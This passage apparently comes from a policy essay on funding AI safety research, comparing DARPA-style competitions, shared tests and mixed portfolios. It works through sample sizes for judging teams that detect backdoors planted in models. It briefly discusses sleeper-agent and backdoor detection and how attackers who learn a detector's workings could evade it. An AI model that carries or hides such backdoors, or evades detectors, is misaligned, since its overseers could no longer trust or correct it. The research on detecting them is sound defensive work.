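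Forethought also suggests that companies may have to keep some details of their audits secret. This conflicts with a useful practice in DARPA's speech program, where contractors explained their methods to one another at workshops. If an attacker could learn how a detector works, a funder might have to share the best methods only with the teams and the companies that need them.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in training. An evaluator can partly check for this by having different groups plant faults using different methods, and leaving one method out of all the practice material. A detector that finds the faults planted by that method is less likely to have learned only one group's methods, though it could still miss a natural fault. Questions like what it means to understand a model can't be tested this way, because there is nothing to plant.

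### How large a test does a funder need before it cuts a team?

Suppose a funder can fund only one of two teams whose tools detect planted faults. In the long run, the better tool would detect 70 percent of the faults and the weaker one 60 percent (both rates are invented for illustration). The evaluator tests each tool on its own random sample of n faulty models.

The average difference between the scores is 10 percentage points. Its standard error is:

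standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / n + 0.6 × 0.4 / n) = √(0.45 / n)

With 50 models for each team, the standard error is √(0.45 / 50), or 0.095, so the expected difference of 0.10 is 1.05 standard errors above zero. Assuming a normal distribution, the weaker team will come out ahead about 15 percent of the time. With 200 models each, the standard error is 0.047, the expected difference is 2.1 standard errors above zero, and the weaker team will come out ahead only about 2 percent of the time.

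A difference of ten points is large, and smaller differences take more models to detect. If the teams' true rates were 65 and 70 percent, the evaluator would need about 740 models for each team to reduce the risk of the weaker team scoring higher to 2 percent. The hidden test in TrojAI's first round for language models had only 12 models. With 12 faulty models each, a team at 60 percent would beat a team at 70 percent about 23 percent of the time and tie with it another 15 percent.

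As in NIST's speech tests, giving both teams the same test items can reduce the role of luck. Suppose both tools would detect the same 52 percent of the faults, the better one alone another 18 percent, and the weaker one alone another 8 percent. Their overall rates are still 70 and 60 percent, but on a shared test of 50 models the weaker team would come out ahead only about 8 percent of the time, instead of 15 percent with different items.

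A funder can also wait for a second test before dropping a team. If it drops a team only after that team has lost two separate tests of 50 models, it will drop the better team about 2 percent of the time. About a quarter of the time, each team will win once, so the funder needs enough money to keep both.

These sample sizes count only the faulty models. A tool that flagged every model as faulty would have a detection rate of 100 percent, so the evaluator also needs clean models to count false alarms. A test with 200 faulty models might therefore need 400 in all, and somebody has to train or modify each one. If they all come from a few similar recipes, they provide less evidence than the same number of more varied models would. A safety funder that can afford only 50 models should use the scores to decide what to ask the teams, and cut a team only if it is very far behind or has other serious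 problems.

### A full DARPA-style program

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* comes closest to proposing a full DARPA-style program. The Institute for Progress proposes a $250 million pilot in which one group of teams tries to corrupt AI models and another tries to detect and prevent the corruption. A deputy director from DARPA would choose the teams, and about 80 percent of the work would take place outside the new office running the program. The institute says TrojAI addressed "exactly the right problem" but was too small and worked too little with the leading AI companies.

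The proposal's criteria for judging the pilot include the success of the attacks and the value of a planned exercise, but there is no common score for deciding which teams to keep. As in DARPA's GARD program, scores would depend on the attackers as well as the defenses, so a falling detection rate could result from better attacks rather than worse defenses.

Fist and colleagues propose a smaller competition, with a clearer selection rule, to develop tools that verify how others use their AI computing power. Expert judges would choose the best proposals, and each chosen team would get a research budget and a small computing cluster. The teams would then make mock agreements about how to use the clusters, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. Because the judges would select teams before the contest began, a bad test score could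 not end a team's work halfway through, but a promising team with a poor proposal might never get to compete.

A full program makes the most sense when the government needs a particular tool soon and several groups could plausibly build it. When it fails, it usually either eliminates the better team because of results on a small test or pushes every team toward the method that currently scores best.

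### A shared test that does not decide funding

Krier and Wang want the government to commission tests and rely on prestige to motivate work on them. Their proposed office, TELOS, would pay outside experts to build tests on subjects that companies neglect, such as understanding the inner workings of AI models. It would then endorse the tests and publish the scores. A one-year pilot would cost $50 million, half for five tests at $5 million each and half for staff, workshops and outside experts.

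Prestige costs much less than research contracts, but a company can ignore a test that makes its product look bad. Krier and Wang would count adoption by leading companies as a sign of success, which might tempt the office to choose tests that companies like. Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study of 60 tests for language models, which found that scores now usually do. A $5 million test would be an expensive way to track progress if it were useful for only a year.

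Funders can also offer simple prizes. Fist and colleagues suggest paying whoever solves a precisely defined verification problem, so the funder provides no research money in advance and doesn't have to drop any teams. A Senate bill would create a temporary federal prize program for AI research, along with shared facilities for testing AI, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A prize costs the funder little if everyone fails, but it favors groups that can already pay for their own work.

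A shared test gives a program manager many of the benefits of DARPA's method without threatening teams with the loss of their funding. In TrojAI, teams that had met a target often then tried riskier detectors. But the funder doesn't have to act on the scores, so it may keep paying a team that has failed for years.

### A mixed portfolio

A funder can also split its money between teams that take a common test and exploratory grants that do not depend on scores. DARPA did something like this when it set aside money for unconventional methods in its EARS speech program. For AI verification, Fist and colleagues want DARPA to build working prototypes while the National Science Foundation funds the underlying science. They propose running both programs in parallel with a verification consortium that CAISI and industry would lead jointly.

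Other groups support parts of this design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the government fund research on how AI models work and favor understandable systems when it buys AI. The federation's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* calls for funding agencies to share a set of priorities and for the government to publish a yearly survey of progress. Overseers could use such a survey to learn about work that has no score. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) supports giving individual scientists more freedom to choose their questions, though it is about science in general.

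Exploratory grants can keep weak research funded. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they cannot tell a neglected breakthrough from work that people rightly ignore. They suggest time limits and some use of lotteries among proposals that pass a basic quality check. AI Forge's projects would be a poor model for these grants because a new method may need more than a year to catch up with the standard one.

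| Design | Closest proposals | Proposed cost | Main ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DARPA-style program | Institute for Progress; Fist and colleagues | $250 million for a pilot | Drops the better team; narrows research; weak attackers flatter the defenses |
| Shared test that does not decide funding | Krier and Wang | $50 million for five tests and the office that runs them | Companies ignore it; the test wears out; weak teams keep their money |
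| Mixed portfolio | Lotfi and colleagues; parts of the other proposals | No overall figure | Protects weak research; overseers see no score for part of the money |

A mix of shared tests and exploratory grants suits most public funders of AI safety best, because their projects range from detecting backdoors to working out what alignment means. At the prices in these proposals, a funder with $50 million could spend $10 million on two shared tests, $24 million on eight teams that take them, and $16 million on 16 exploratory grants of $1 million each. With four teams on each test, the funder could compare methods and still learn something if one team left. The exploratory grants should last about three years, and the funder should promise at the start not to move the grant money to whichever team is leading the tests.
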